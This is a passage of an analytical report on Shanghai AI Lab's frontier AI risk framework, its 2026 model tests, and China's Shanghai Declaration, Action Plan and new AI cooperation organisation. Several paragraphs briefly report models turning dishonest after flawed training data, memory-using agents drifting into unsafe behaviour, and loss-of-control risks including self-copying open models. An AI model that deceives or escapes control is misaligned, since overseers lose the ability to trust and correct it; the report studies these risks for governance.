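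Even companies' own frameworks tend to commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. The laboratory's rule for the red zone is worded more firmly, but a company gives up more by making such a promise about its own products than a research institute does by recommending it to others.

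Stelling and colleagues point to a Californian law, SB-53, under which a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These rules would apply to the Shanghai guideline only if a developer they cover adopted it as its own framework. On his Tsinghua University page, Zhou describes the laboratory's technical report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but he doesn't name any.

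### The 2026 versions

In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It covers tests of 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updates five of the seven risk areas. The two areas left out are collusion and biological and chemical risks, and the second is where the 2025 results had most needed further work. The 2025 overview table gave a zone for each experiment, but the 2026 table does not, so it is harder to see whether models had moved closer to a red line.

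The new report covers causes and remedies in more depth. Models became dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1 to 5 percent of their training data was flawed. Newer reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion than earlier ones, though most of these tests measured how well they persuaded other AI models. The researchers also developed a training method that reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62 percent without making the trained models less capable.

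In the hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderately hard problems but failed those that needed long planning, and they typically couldn't recover from their own errors. These results cover models available by the end of January 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Liu and colleagues also studied AI agents that store memories and build their own tools, and can develop unsafe behaviour as they do so. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. This supports Zhou's complaint that developers add safety too late, after models are finished, because a reminder in a prompt is one of the last safeguards they can add. Taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe, though this result is tentative.

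Concordia tracks similar risks on a separate monitoring platform, using its own indices instead of the laboratory's zones. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an earlier analysis of that data, found that the highest index had risen over a year by 17 percent for chemical risks and by 50 percent for loss of control. Indices for the GPT and Claude models stayed consistently low. By August 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold is Concordia's own, so those models had not necessarily crossed one of the laboratory's red lines, but the increase is a good reason not to rely on the mostly green results of 2025.

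The laboratory organised the Scientific Frontiers forum again on 17 July 2026, under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Long and Wang's (2026) report for Science and Technology Daily, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, describes a keynote by Zhou that was mainly about capability. He said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5 to 88 percent in a year, while the best model still completed only 3 percent of tasks that required a whole scientific discovery. He attributed the difference to the speed of feedback, because a programmer can check code in seconds and an experiment may take months.

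Other speakers at the forum discussed safety, particularly that of open models. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the question was how to release them. He suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from training data, because it is hard to remove from a model after training. He also wanted cloud companies to check who their users are, so that only trusted people could use high-risk abilities.

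That November, Concordia and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published guidance on the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to version 2.0 of the framework by the laboratory and Concordia. Version 2.0 has six stages and keeps the red and yellow lines, with specific red lines for areas such as cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Many of its procedures assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded the model.

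Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to act on weaker warning signs before release, since they can't rely on safeguards afterwards. They also add a fourth part to the E-T-C analysis, societal resilience, or how well society could withstand the harm. They leave out loss of control because they say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That seems doubtful, because a developer can't withdraw an openly released model that has started copying itself.

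## The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan: what they say and who shaped them

The World AI Conference also issued two non-binding governance documents, the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. Both follow a policy that China announced in October 2023, nine months before Zhou Bowen presented his AI-45° Law. Nobody from Shanghai AI Lab appears as a drafter in the official texts or in press reports about them.

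### Who issued them

Accounts differ on whose document the Declaration was. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the conference issued it. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) describes the event as "adopting" it, while the same paper's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says the city "released" it. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) treats it as a statement by China. The verb matters because adoption suggests that the participants agreed to the text, while a city can release a document by itself. None of these accounts describes a vote or names a country that signed.

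The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) uses phrases like "we agree" and "we resolve" throughout but never identifies who "we" are. About 1,000 people attended the opening ceremony, including Brazil's chief justice and the head of the UN's industrial development agency, but attending did not commit their institutions to anything. The last paragraph looks forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already agreed to the text.

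The Action Plan is similar to the Declaration. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) names the 2025 conference as its publisher. Most of its 13 points are phrased as "we need to". It has no signatories, deadlines or budget, and no ministry or agency is responsible for carrying it out.

Neither document has legal force, since a treaty needs identifiable parties that consent to it, but both carry some official weight. UNIDO's *WAIC 2024* (2024), a notice from the UN's industrial development agency, lists nine hosts of the 2024 conference. They include the foreign ministry, the planning agency, the internet regulator and the Shanghai government, but not the laboratory. These hosts are unlikely to have let the conference publish a position on global governance that Beijing disliked.

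### The 2023 initiative behind both texts

Many of the Declaration's ideas come from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the Declaration as an attempt to extend the Initiative and put it into practice. Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, had no stated part in the drafting, but the wording of the documents supports this account.

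The Chinese text of the Initiative asks countries to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The opening paragraphs of the Declaration and the Action Plan list the same four qualities in the same order. The Initiative also warns of misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime, and the Declaration repeats that list. Both tell suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and both oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion. The Declaration evidently draws on the Initiative or on other official texts based on it.

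The Declaration and the Action Plan both name the UN as the main channel for global AI governance and give a lot of space to the needs of developing countries. China was pursuing similar aims at the UN. On 1 July 2024, three days before the Declaration, the General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity. China Daily counted more than 140 co-sponsors.

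### Safety provisions in the two documents

The second of the Declaration's five parts is about safety. It starts with data security and privacy, then calls for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It asks countries to subject research to ethical review and to set up a testing system based on risk levels, so that a medical system, for example, might face stricter tests than a music recommender. Other passages concern hacking, disinformation and the theft of personal information. The Declaration also calls for AI tools to help prevent AI risks, with people supervising the tools and still making the decisions.

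Most of these dangers come from how people use AI. The Declaration does not mention loss of human control, which Zhou raised in his keynote that day, although its emphasis on human supervision is related.

The Action Plan goes further on safety, mainly in point 10. It retains testing, graded management of risks and traceability, and adds timely risk assessment, emergency response, the sharing of information about threats, and research to make AI more transparent and interpretable. Point 5 adds technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Under point 9, public bodies would regularly check the AI systems they use in hospitals, schools and transport.

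More unusually, Point 12 proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, so that a developer that had passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. This would require countries to trust each other's testers, and probably to agree on what to test for. The proposal appears in a list of ways to help developing countries, next to joint laboratories and training programmes. The drafters apparently saw safety testing partly as something that advanced countries could share with others.

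Several of these provisions fit the laboratory's work, since it tests models and includes interpretability in its Causal Ladder. The passage on research funding in point 10 also resembles Zhou's complaint that safety gets too little investment. But the foreign ministry's English version only calls for more investment in "technological research and development" and lists interpretability, transparency and safety as separate aims. In the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), the money is for making AI more interpretable, transparent and safe, but neither version specifies what share should go to safety.

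The laboratory's most distinctive proposals are missing from both documents, neither of which mentions the AI-45° Law, red lines or loss of control. The Action Plan tells countries to assess risks and respond to emergencies but, unlike the laboratory's framework of the same month, does not say which results should make a developer stop.

Both documents pair development with safety, as Zhou's law does. This is weak evidence of the laboratory's influence, because the Initiative had already included a call for countries to give equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重) in October 2023. Zhou's law is more specific because it compares rates of progress, which neither document does. The leadership's language may instead have influenced Zhou. When Fan and Jiang interviewed him in 2026, he praised China's top leadership for its "coordinating development and security" strategy and called its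 long-term consistency rare. As director of a state-backed institute, he had good reasons to present his own idea in terms that the leadership already used.

### The evidence on who wrote them

There is no public evidence that the laboratory helped write either document, whether through Zhou, Qiao Yu, Wang Yingchun or its governance research centre. They may still have had a role, since neither document names any drafter and officials may have consulted them privately.

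The conference issued the Declaration on the day of Zhou's first speech about the 45° line, so the text was almost certainly finished before he spoke. If he or his colleagues influenced it, they almost certainly did so through earlier, private advice. By July 2025 the 45° idea had been public for a year, and Huo Fupeng of the planning agency's innovation centre praised it on the day the Action Plan came out. The plan's drafters had ample opportunity to include it.

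The Declaration and the Action Plan don't list initiators or individual contributors, but other governance projects do credit the laboratory and Qiao in these ways. In July 2024 the laboratory was a founding member of the West Bund Dialogue, a network for discussing AI safety and governance. The network's founding statement lists it second among seven initiators, after Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ahead of the Xuhui district government. Huawei and the research institutes of Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime were among the co-initiators. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists Qiao as a contributor.

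The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025 is a separate document from the Declaration, despite the similar name, and the laboratory's part in it is well documented. The laboratory, Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qizhi Institute and the Safe AI Forum co-hosted the scientists' dialogue that produced it, and Geopolitechs lists Zhou among the people who discussed it. The signatories wanted developers to run internal checks and outside assessments before deployment. A developer whose model could help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, for instance, would have to tell the government. The signatories also proposed an international body to bring together national safety agencies and standardise their tests.

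Yao and other scientists presented the Consensus on the evening of 25 July, and the conference published the Action Plan the next day. Only the Consensus includes red lines. Scientists can agree on red lines more easily than a government can, because a government would have to enforce them against its own companies. The Action Plan was also probably complete before the Consensus was, so its drafters may not have rejected the idea of red lines.

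Zhou's 2026 interview counts as a public endorsement of China's general approach. He said that China's policy was steady, while America's swung between its two parties and European governments disagreed with one another. He also said that international scholars were paying more attention to Chinese voices on governance. He did not discuss the Shanghai Declaration or the Action Plan, or claim to have helped write either.

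The remaining evidence is that Zhou was at the same event. Xinhua's 2024 article reports the Declaration and, two paragraphs later, quotes Zhou's keynote on the risks of AI, but the reporter doesn't connect the two.

Other Shanghai institutions could also have advised on the documents. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance officially launched at the opening ceremony of the 2025 conference, according to its executive director, Chen (2026), in *AI for good, co-creating the future*. There is no public evidence that the centre drafted the Action Plan either, but its prominent launch shows that the laboratory was not the only local institution with a recognised role in governance.

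### How outsiders judged them

Cai's assessment of the Declaration is mostly favourable. She argues that it excludes no country because it has no membership, which could help prevent AI governance from splitting into rival camps. She also finds it largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. But she thinks that China has long been weak at building international mechanisms, and that its proposals struggle at first because of ideological bias and a lack of platforms. Cai doesn't discuss one drawback of having no membership, which is that there are no members to hold to their promises.

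Concordia AI thought the Action Plan strongly supported international safety measures, particularly joint testing and emergency protocols, but doubted its practical effect. The plan came out in the conference's name instead of the central government's, and no public body was responsible for implementing it. These criticisms are fair. For example, "emergency response" means little until someone decides who must report an incident, to whom, and who can order a system shut down.

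Geopolitechs compared the Action Plan with the American AI plan released a few days earlier. Both governments wanted more innovation and infrastructure. The American plan stressed US leadership in setting global standards, while the Chinese one relied on the UN and promised help to developing countries. The Action Plan was therefore partly a diplomatic offer, which may explain why it proposes many forms of cooperation but imposes few obligations.

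A year later, Fudan researchers were more positive in *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao and colleagues, 2026). They saw governance since the Action Plan as moving from principles to mechanisms and projects, and cited the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Point 11 of the plan had supported both, but the UN had already proposed them, so their creation is weak evidence of the plan's own effect.

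The Fudan report also calls for measures that were still missing. Yao and colleagues want countries to define intolerable risks together, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems, and to draw clear red lines around them. They observe that governments have shifted their attention from safety to development since 2025.

### Xi's keynote in 2026

Some of the missing language appeared when Xi opened the 2026 conference. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control". The Action Plan already included emergency response but not early warning. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, noticed that the speech explicitly mentioned "loss of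 control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, she called this Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically for AI.

The laboratory's use of yellow lines as early warnings is not enough reason to credit it, because warning systems are a common part of disaster planning and many scientists had been talking about loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation in the same collection. She suggests that Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and had to take it more seriously once the models approached the frontier. Arcesati is also unsure that Xi meant what safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control or cybersecurity.

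Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan that the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments jointly issued on the day of Xi's speech. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. Because it names its issuers, Concordia's complaint about unnamed issuers does not apply to it, but it does not assign anyone the safety tasks in the 2025 plan.

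### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most concrete result is a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on the day the Action Plan appeared. Its three original goals closely matched his three suggestions at the 2024 conference: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. So it came more from Chinese diplomacy than from the Action Plan, whose 13 points don't mention it.

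Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation was still being set up (Yicai, 2026). Unlike the two conference documents, the agreement has named parties and a ratification process.

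UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But it is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* interprets it as an attempt to build a parallel order beyond Western influence, and notes that no Western country signed. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that China's earlier technology-governance bodies had not been especially successful. She found this offer more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in it.

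As a research institute, the laboratory has no obvious seat in the organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The members are states, and the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The laboratory could still contribute through working groups and subsidiary bodies that the Council may create, or through the organisation's planned joint research and training. Its experience in testing models would be useful there, especially since SESEC considers most members' technical capabilities limited. But the organisation's leadership was still unsettled in July 2026, and no announced post, working group or contract involves the laboratory.
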